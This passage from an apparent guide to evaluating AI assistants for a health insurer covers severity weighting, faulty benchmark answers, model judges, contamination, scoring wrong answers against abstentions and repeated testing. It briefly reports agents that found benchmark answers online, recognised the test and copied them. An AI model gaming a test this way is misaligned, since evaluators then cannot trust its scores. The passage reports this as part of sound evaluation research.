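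A severity-weighted score can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose one version of the assistant makes 40 low-severity errors in 1,000 answers and another makes 10 high-severity ones. Both score 0.01 for risk (0.04 × 0.25 and 0.01 × 1), but the second makes ten times as many serious errors as the insurer will tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good in an average. The insurer should therefore set its limit on serious errors alone, and use the weighted score only to choose between versions that meet the limit.

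Medicine has an obvious need for severity grading, and Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a way to automate it. The software looks for risky language, such as instructions to stop a drug or go to an emergency room, and each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand. The score adds up the weights and adjusts for the length of the answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total weight of risky phrases}}{1 + \log(1 + \text{number of tokens})}$$

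Doshi tried this on three sizes of an older model, FLAN-T5, with 200 invented patient questions. The largest model used urgent language in 33.5% of its answers, and the middle-sized model did so in 2.0%.

The score doesn't account for whether an answer is correct, so "go to the emergency room" raises it whether the patient has chest pain or a cold. The largest model was therefore not necessarily the most dangerous. Some of the test questions described chest tightness and shortness of breath, for which urgent language may well be right. The score can also miss dangerous advice phrased in words that aren't on the list. Doshi acknowledges these limits and offers the score as a way to compare models, not as a measure of harm. Weighting errors by their consequences is still useful, but the insurer should apply the weights only after a grader has established that the answer is wrong.

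### Fixing a tolerable rate

The insurer has to judge whether one serious error in 1,000 answers is acceptable, because no calculation can settle it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the organisation using a system is best placed to decide, because it knows its customers, its industry and the rules it works under. The insurer could start by comparing the limit with its telephone staff's error rate. If they make the same error twice in 1,000 answers, the limit would be an improvement, but if they make it once in 5,000, members would be worse off. The insurer could also estimate the cost, which would be $40,000 a month for 20 serious errors at an average of $2,000 each. That figure leaves out much of the harm to a member who goes without treatment because of a false "no".

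Other industries set much stricter limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite a safety equipment standard whose highest level requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. At the insurer's volume, that limit would allow about one serious error every five months.

The insurer also has to say which questions the error rate covers. Suppose three in ten questions, or 6,000 a month, are about coverage, and serious errors can occur only on these. The same 20 errors are then 1 in 300 of those questions. A tester who applied the limit of 1 in 1,000 to coverage questions alone would be setting a standard more than three times as strict as the insurer intended.

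### Errors in reference answers

A reference answer is the answer that a grader treats as correct. For the insurer, two clerks could use the plan documents to write each answer independently, noting the clause they relied on, and a third could settle any differences. Each answer also needs a date, because plans change. This work is slow, and well-known benchmarks have often contained wrong reference answers.

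At Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues checked τ-bench by hand (*SABER*, 2025). Rabanser and colleagues report that this audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. In one, the airline's policy allowed a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the reference solution issued a $150 certificate anyway, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned version also lists tasks that were impossible because they involved dates in the past. Apart from these errors, 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary detail. In the shop tasks, for example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the benchmark accepted only one.

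Kirgis and colleagues audited the 50 tasks before they learned of this audit and found errors in 25. The two audits agreed on 41 tasks, including 20 that both considered faulty. It is therefore fairly certain that about half of the tasks had problems, but careful people still disagreed about nearly a fifth of the 50.

Correcting the benchmark changed which model came first. Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on the original and corrected airline tasks and averaged three runs:

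| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 rose from last place to first. The clearer instructions made the tasks easier as well as fairer, which may explain some of the improvement, but an airline that used the original scores to choose a model could have bought the wrong one.

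Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks instead of correcting them. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all five runs, averaged over 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This means the agents reliably completed an average of about 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the 25 sound ones, so they had almost never reliably completed the faulty tasks. However, the auditors had looked first at tasks that nearly every agent failed. That method is good at finding faults that lower scores and much worse at finding faults that raise them.

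Faulty reference answers can distort other measurements too. A model that confidently gives a correct answer appears overconfident if the reference answer is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably when they used only the sound tasks.

Very hard questions bring a different problem, because few people can check the answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a collection of 2,500 such questions from many academic fields. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Some other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a number of load cycles. The reference answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. All 99 were text-only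 questions that needed several steps of reasoning and called for a single exact answer, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, have since systematically revised the whole collection.

The way the exam was built helps explain these errors. The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes per question, and they excused reviewers from checking any answer that would take more than five minutes to work out. They also discarded exact-answer questions that a model got right, which makes the exam harder but also raises the proportion of faulty answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model correctly answers 60% of the other 950. The filter removes 570 sound questions and leaves 380. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones survive, because the model's answer rarely matches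 a wrong reference. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to almost 12%. Benchmarks that keep only questions some model has failed, including the separate and much easier test by Kelly and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, therefore need especially careful checking.

Easy questions can also be faulty. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks that many researchers considered solved. They removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions, nearly 9%. One of these contradicted itself, giving the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end. In three reading benchmarks, they removed about a quarter of the questions, including "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures.

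The remaining failures were real, and researchers had been dismissing them as noise. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, none of the leading models of January 2025 answered every question correctly. In one question that several models failed, someone stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", and the model must say whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Wrong reference answers matter for the insurer because its limit is far below the error rate of most benchmarks. If 10 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a perfect assistant will appear to make ten errors, when the insurer allows only one.

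Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty questions by giving every question to several models and inspecting by hand those that at least one model got wrong. This saves a lot of reading, but it can't find a wrong reference answer if all the models give the same answer. The insurer would face this risk if its clerks drafted the reference answers with a language model, because the assistant might make the same mistake as the draft. The insurer should therefore also recheck a random sample of the questions where all the models match the reference answer.

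Checking a benchmark's tasks before release is worth the effort. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark with 580 tasks, researchers used software to replay the reference solutions, reviewed every task by hand, and corrected 101 tasks before including them. They also had a person try selected tasks that the models had failed in every attempt, to check that the tasks could be solved.

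### Choosing a grader

Exact matching is the simplest way to grade. A program accepts the model's answer only if it is identical to the reference answer. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used this method for at least some questions. It suits numbers and multiple-choice answers, but a correct answer to a member's question can be worded in many ways. The insurer could make the assistant end each reply with "covered" or "not covered" and match only that, but the program would then not detect an explanation that contradicts the last line.

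People can read the whole reply, but they are slow and don't always agree. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a physics solution reached the correct answer, 86% on whether it contained an error anywhere, and only 43% on which step contained the first error. Graders will probably agree more often if the insurer asks them whether a reply gets the coverage right than whether it is good.

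The third option is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It is cheap enough to run on every answer, but testers need to know its error rate. Kirgis and colleagues asked two models to find the faulty tasks in τ-bench and compared the results with their own audit, in which they had found 25 faulty tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 24 of them but also flagged 9 sound tasks. GPT-5 identified 23 and flagged 12 sound ones. Either model could help choose which tasks a person should read, but neither could be trusted to remove tasks without a check.

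Model judges also depend heavily on the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in 237 solutions to physics questions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges averaged 0.64 without the reference answer and 0.80 with a correct one, but the improvement came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer. There was no sign that the reference helped the judges detect faulty reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer.

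The researchers then gave seven of the judges false reference answers and told them that these were correct. When the false reference matched a solution's wrong answer, the judges flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true reference and 39 points less often than with no reference. When the false reference contradicted a sound solution, the judges flagged the solution 58 points more often, usually by claiming to find a mistake in the middle of the reasoning. A wrong reference answer is therefore worse than none, and a judge's detailed explanation is poor evidence that it has found a real error. These were difficult physics problems, and judges may do better on insurance questions, but the insurer would need to measure that.

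Even a very good judge will produce mostly false alarms when serious errors are rare. Suppose the assistant gives 20,000 answers, of which 20 contain a serious error. The judge catches 90% of the serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers. It will flag 18 serious errors and about 200 harmless answers, so only about one flag in twelve is right. If the insurer counted every flag as an error, it would overestimate the number of serious errors more than tenfold. Clerks can read the flagged answers in a few hours and correct the count. To estimate how many errors the judge misses, they also have to read a random selection of the answers it passed, or give it answers with known errors.

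### Keeping some questions secret

A model's training data may contain the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which can include published benchmarks, copies of them and web pages that discuss the answers. The model may then give a memorized answer that is right and fail on a new question of the same kind.

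Testers have several ways to look for it, and none is conclusive. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three on MMLU, the test of general knowledge:

- They searched the web for 513 of the questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained a substantial part of the wording together with the correct answer. This shows that the question was available, but not that any model learned it.
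- They reworded 100 questions, in one version by describing the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. A model that had memorised the original wording would do worse in this way, but so would one that found the indirect version harder to understand.
- They hid part of a question and asked the models to restore it. On average, the models reproduced a hidden wrong option exactly 14.2% of the time and a hidden word from the question 47.4% of the time.

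Restoring the wrong options is better evidence of memorisation, because the correct answer gives little help in guessing their exact wording. Restoring a missing word is much weaker evidence, because the word is often easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. Reddy M and Karmakar nevertheless combine the two results and report signs of memorisation for 72.5% of questions, which is probably far too high. The set-up may also have been faulty, because DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model, got only 29% of the original questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%.

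A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the scores. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, which suggests that the original scores were partly due to contamination. Benchmark builders can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the test files. Developers can search for the string and leave those files out of training. If a model reproduces the string, it was probably trained on the files.

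Agents with internet access can find answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that came across the benchmark's data on a public website, recognised it as a test for AI systems and copied the answers. In a software benchmark, agents could find the later repair in the project's history. Evaluators can detect this copying only from a record of what the agent did, because the final answer looks the same as an honest one.

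The insurer's questions come from private records, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data at first. But each test sends them to the company that runs the model, which could train on them, and the insurer's own engineers may adjust the assistant until it gets those particular questions right. The insurer should therefore give the engineers one set of questions to work with, keep another secret for the final test, and have a contract that forbids the company to train on the questions. It should replace secret questions as they become known.

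But secrecy makes wrong reference answers harder to find. Outsiders could discover the errors in τ-bench and *Humanity's Last Exam* because the questions and answers were available to them. Only the owner's staff can check a secret test. The insurer can reduce this problem by letting an independent reviewer see the secret questions under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing questions it no longer uses, with members' details removed.

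## Scoring wrong answers against "I don't know"

When a member asks the health insurer's assistant about coverage, it can answer correctly, answer wrongly or say "I don't know". A wrong answer may leave the member with a large bill, whereas "I don't know" only means they have to phone a clerk. Accuracy scoring counts the two responses as equally bad. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is a large part of why models still hallucinate, and they develop the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI.

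One of their examples is Adam Kalai's own birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the date three times and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. The researchers argue that the first stage of training produces a tendency to make up facts, and that the scoring of benchmarks then gives developers a reason not to remove it.

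### Generating text and judging validity

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which developers train further to make a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues asked which errors a base model would make even if its training text contained no false statements.

They compare generating text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. In their imagined test, half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Its verdict counts as "valid" if that probability is above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it generates text then has a lower limit:

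$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of items in the test that the model misjudges.
- |V| is the number of possible valid texts and |E| the number of possible errors.
- δ (delta) compares the model's output with the source of its training text. It is the difference between how often each of them produces texts that the model rates above the cutoff.

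A model can misclassify a text by giving an error a probability above the cutoff, 1/|E|, or by giving a valid text a probability below it. In the first case, each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. In the second case, if the valid texts below the cutoff make up 20% of the training source, they make up 10% of the test. If δ is zero, texts below the cutoff must also make up 20% of what the model generates. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts supply at most |V|/|E| of the output and errors must make up the rest of the 20%.

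The example of an unknown birthday shows how close the limit can be to the actual error rate. Suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. This is right for all the errors but wrong for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is ½. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The limit is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual chance of naming a wrong date is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

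Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model's output contained too many or too few texts above the cutoff, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model toward such improvements. This is a weak form of calibration that concerns how often the model produces these texts, not the confidence it states to a user.

The theorem is consistent with some language models never hallucinating. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the theorem against such models. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1, so the lower limit drops to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues add that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and decline all others. They conclude that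 hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't use other people's birthdays to work out one that is missing from its training text. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training text alone.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once in it. A method dating back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the model has not seen. A calibrated base model produces such statements about as often as the source does, and nearly all of the dates in them will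 be wrong. Before any further training, the model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

The full result includes some corrections. If *s* is the share of facts seen once, *N* the number of training examples and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

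With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates, the two middle terms subtract about one percentage point, which leaves 19% minus δ. With a million examples, they subtract more than 12 points. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on the training text containing no information about the missing birthdays. They might as well have been drawn at random after training ended, so a better training method can't help. The supplement also describes a method whose error rate is close to the lower limit, so the theorem can't be made much stronger.

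This explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times. It doesn't explain invented court cases and article titles, because published works usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database. They give a similar explanation for errors in counting letters. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 replied "2" or "3", probably because models process tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The birthday theorem therefore explains one important source of hallucination, and its 20% figure is illustrative and wasn't measured on any model.

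### Why guessing wins when abstention earns nothing

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked about birthdays missing from its training data. Developers have techniques for this, but they usually choose between versions of a model by benchmark scores. Under accuracy scoring, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the better choice whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, as long as some answer would earn the point.

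"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and *Humanity's Last Exam*, and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses model judges to rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know".

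SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, shows the effect on two real models. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed it to show whether models "know what they know". Graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the ideal model answers as many questions as it can while leaving those it isn't confident about. But many people report only the accuracy. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to make a best guess:

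| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini answers more correctly than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports the same pattern from an earlier test, in which o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from declining to answer, not from knowing less.

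The table also suggests that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly. When told to guess, it answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions, which added 5.8 points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. An insurer that chose between these models by accuracy would have picked the one that gives its members wrong answers far more often.

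### Choosing a penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to take points off for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from giving it. This is more than 0 only if

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The threshold *t* is 0 for *L* = 0, 50% for *L* = 1, 75% for *L* = 3 and 90% for *L* = 9. The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, and the Nature version uses 3. A tester can create the same incentives by giving wrong answers 0 points and "I don't know" *t* points. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

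Suppose the insurer tests three assistants with identical knowledge on 100 questions. On 50 of the questions, their answers have a 96% chance of being right, on 30 a 60% chance, and on 20 a 10% chance. The guesser answers everything and on average gets 68 right and 32 wrong. The abstainer answers only the first 50 and gets 48 right and 2 wrong. The third assistant answers whenever its chance of being right is above the threshold. Their expected scores are:

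| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Guesser | Abstainer | Adjusts to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 48 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 36 | 46 | 52 |
| 3 | 75% | −28 | 42 | 42 |
| 9 | 90% | −220 | 30 | 30 |

The guesser scores best only if there is no penalty for errors, and the abstainer is too cautious when the penalty is 1 point. The third assistant scores best or equal best every time, but it has to know the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, test questions that state how errors and abstentions will be scored. School examinations have long stated the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. Examples are India's engineering entrance examination and, formerly, the American SAT. The researchers want to add such instructions to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because they think a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence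 beside hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

The right penalty depends on the use. Horokh and Rizzo compare an invented meaning for an acronym with a mistake about how many people an elevator can carry. A serious error costs the insurer $2,000 on average. If a clerk's time costs $5 per question, each correct answer saves $5, so one serious error cancels the savings from about 400 correct answers. That sets the penalty at about 400, far above the highest in the table, and the confidence threshold at 400/401, or 99.75%. For a question about an office's address, a penalty of 1 might be enough.

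### An experiment with stated and unstated scoring

A developer who reduces a model's hallucinations may lower its score. Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rules would change that. In February 2026, they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all the SimpleQA questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The instructions that accompany their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of the paper's GPT-5.

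They compared each model with and without a simple consistency check. The model answers the question twice, and the same model then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first one, and otherwise the user gets "I don't know". In the table, each pair shows the average score per question without and then with the check:

| Model | Unstated, *L* = 0 | Unstated, *L* = 1 | Stated, *L* = 0 | Stated, *L* = 1 |
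|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. The check cut this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a safeguard that removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the four models. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave a wrong answer twice, as assistant A does with the theft deadline.

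When the models were told how they would be scored, the check improved every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, with a single exception. But they still didn't abstain enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the check. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. Telling a model the penalty for an error is therefore not enough to make it cautious, at least for models of that generation.

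In the column for stated scoring without a penalty, "I don't know" could earn nothing, so the researchers replaced the check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains of one or two points come from that replacement. They show only that a model which knows the rules can stop abstaining when it has no reason to, not that abstaining and accuracy no longer conflict.

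The second column shows that a hidden penalty already favours the check more than a stated one does. The advantage of stating the penalty is that a cautious model no longer has to lose on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.37 on the plain questions and 0.46 when told to guess. A buyer could learn separately how much the model knows and how cautious it is, whereas ordinary accuracy mixes the two.

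The experiment is about incentives, and it can't show how much of today's hallucination is due to scoring, because the researchers did not train one model on penalised tests and another on ordinary ones. In its own summary, OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argues that they encourage developers to build models that guess. That is plausible, and the incentive is real, but its size is unknown.

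### What AA-Omniscience measures

By late 2026, at least one prominent benchmark counted wrong answers separately from abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule above with *L* = 1. Anthropic used the same "net score" in one of its evaluations in 2026.

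The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the version released in October 2026, defines it as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly.

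In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting had the best net score, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave partial answers or none to about 9%, so its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this was the lowest among models with an accuracy of at least 45%, but describes the figure as if it were a share of all factual questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon got exactly 45% right, it was wrong on about 2% of all questions.

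The website Live in the Future made the same mistake when it divided GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concluded that the model gave 1.51 wrong answers for every correct one. The hallucination rate applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, or about 0.65 for every correct answer.

The rate is also a poor measure of a model's usefulness. In June 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that always declined to answer would score 0%. OpenAI similarly points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right.

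The choice between two good models can depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, and a model with 45% right and 2.3% wrong scores about 43. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 falls to about −29 and the other model to about 24. Either model might behave differently if the question stated the higher penalty, but an insurer for whom errors are costly should not choose by the net score alone.

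### Whether the new scoring changed behaviour

Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. In November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the leader scored 13. The other 36 would have scored at least as well by declining every question. A year later, the leader scored 67, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. In April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate was 17% and the highest accuracy was 57%.

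Knowing more doesn't automatically lower a model's hallucination rate, because the rate leaves out correct answers. It falls only when the model declines or partly answers a larger share of the questions it can't get right, which is the behaviour that penalties for wrong answers reward. Developers don't seem to have trained on the published questions, since scores on the public and private parts of the test were almost identical across 86 models.

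Still, the link to scoring is weak. GPT-5-mini already declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions before AA-Omniscience existed, and when the benchmark appeared, Anthropic's lead came from low hallucination rates, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Some developers were evidently already working on abstention for other reasons, such as customer complaints. The lowest rate on a list also tends to fall as more models are added. Claude Fable 5.2 reached the top mainly through accuracy, with a hallucination rate above 50%. To measure the effect of scoring, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with penalties for errors and one without, and compare them on ordinary questions.

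### Objections to penalising errors

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit of open rubrics and say that tests without stated scoring are closer to real use. A model could learn to be careful only when the question mentions a penalty, just as students guess less in exams with negative marking. Companies can partly solve this by stating the stakes in the standing instructions sent with every question. The insurer should then test the assistant with exactly those instructions. It also needs questions where the stakes are only implied. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday, which hardly matters in casual conversation but may matter a lot when a hospital uses it to identify a patient.

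Users may also prefer an assistant that always answers. The consistency check raised the share of questions that GPT-5 declined from about 7% to 44%, and few customers would accept that. SimpleQA exaggerates the problem, because its questions are meant to be hard. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes Google's later 1,000-question version, says that the original selection favoured questions that were difficult for GPT-4. A good assistant can also give a reply between a full answer and a refusal, such as saying "I would guess" or explaining which part of the answer it has checked. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three-way grading ignores such replies. The objection remains serious for companies that compete for users, because people notice a refusal at once but often accept a wrong answer as correct, as Zhou and colleagues found.

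Organisations that run leaderboards have little reason to change a score that everybody understands, particularly if the change breaks comparisons with older models. They would also have to agree on a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reply that an arbitrary penalty is fair as long as the question states it, and that one model can do well under every penalty. According to Raschka, Artificial Analysis has nonetheless changed its general Intelligence Index, which now gives 10% of its weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and another 5% to the share of failures that are not hallucinations.

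That combination has its own flaw, because a model can lose points by answering one more question correctly. If the index simply adds the weighted percentages, a model with 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions out of 100 gets 10.04 points from these results. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 to 12/20, and the contribution falls to 10.00. A plain penalty for each error avoids this. Publishing the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers would be simpler still, and would let buyers apply their own penalty.

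Finally, a model may learn to decline questions that it could have answered. A test can detect this by including a round without a penalty, as the results for GPT-5-mini show. If the health insurer's assistant declined 2,000 of its 20,000 questions a month, the insurer would pay clerks $10,000 to answer them, which is worthwhile if declining prevents at least five serious errors. But some members won't ring a clerk after an "I don't know", and they may go without treatment that the plan covers.

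## Repeating and rewording the same question

A health insurer's assistant may answer correctly when one member asks whether the plan covers a knee scan, then answer incorrectly when another member with the same plan asks an hour later. If the insurer tests each question only once, it will record only one of these answers. It therefore has to ask each question several times and in several forms, and report the worst results alongside the average.

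### A procedure for repeated testing

The insurer first writes close variants of each test question. Some can be rewordings with the same meaning, such as "does my plan cover a knee scan?" and "will u pay for an mri on my knee". Others can change a detail, such as asking about the hip instead of the knee, which requires the same skill but may change the answer. A prompt family is a question together with close variants that test the same skill at the same difficulty.

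The tester then runs every prompt in the family several times, with the model version, standing instructions and settings that members will get. Running 100 families of four prompts six times each produces 2,400 answers to grade. Suppose 12 of them, or 0.5%, contain a serious error. If all 12 came from two prompts in different families that failed every time, 98 families are free of serious errors and the insurer knows what to fix. If they fell in 12 different families, only 88 are free of them, and a tester who repeats a failed prompt will usually get a right answer. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the insurer should also report the share of families with at least one serious error and list the worst ones.

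Grading 2,400 answers at a minute each would take a clerk 40 hours. Software can help by comparing the verdicts, "covered" or "not covered", across rewordings of the same question. If two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody has written a reference answer. But the comparison can't find an error that the assistant makes every time.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers score repeated runs with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs on a question is correct, and pass^k, the probability that all *k* are correct. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*.

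The two assistants from the theft insurance example show how much the measures can differ. Assistant A always failed the one question in five that was about the theft deadline, while assistant B got each question right eight times out of ten.

| | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Assistant B | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |

pass@k suits work in which something reliably picks out a correct answer, as when a programmer asks for four versions of a repair and runs the software's tests on each. An insurance customer gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right, so pass^k is more relevant. It still doesn't measure how many people get a wrong answer. A and B both mislead one customer in five, if all the questions are equally common. pass^4 favours A because its errors are concentrated, but every customer who asks A about the deadline is misled.

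Testers don't know *p*, so they estimate both measures from *n* runs, of which *c* were correct:

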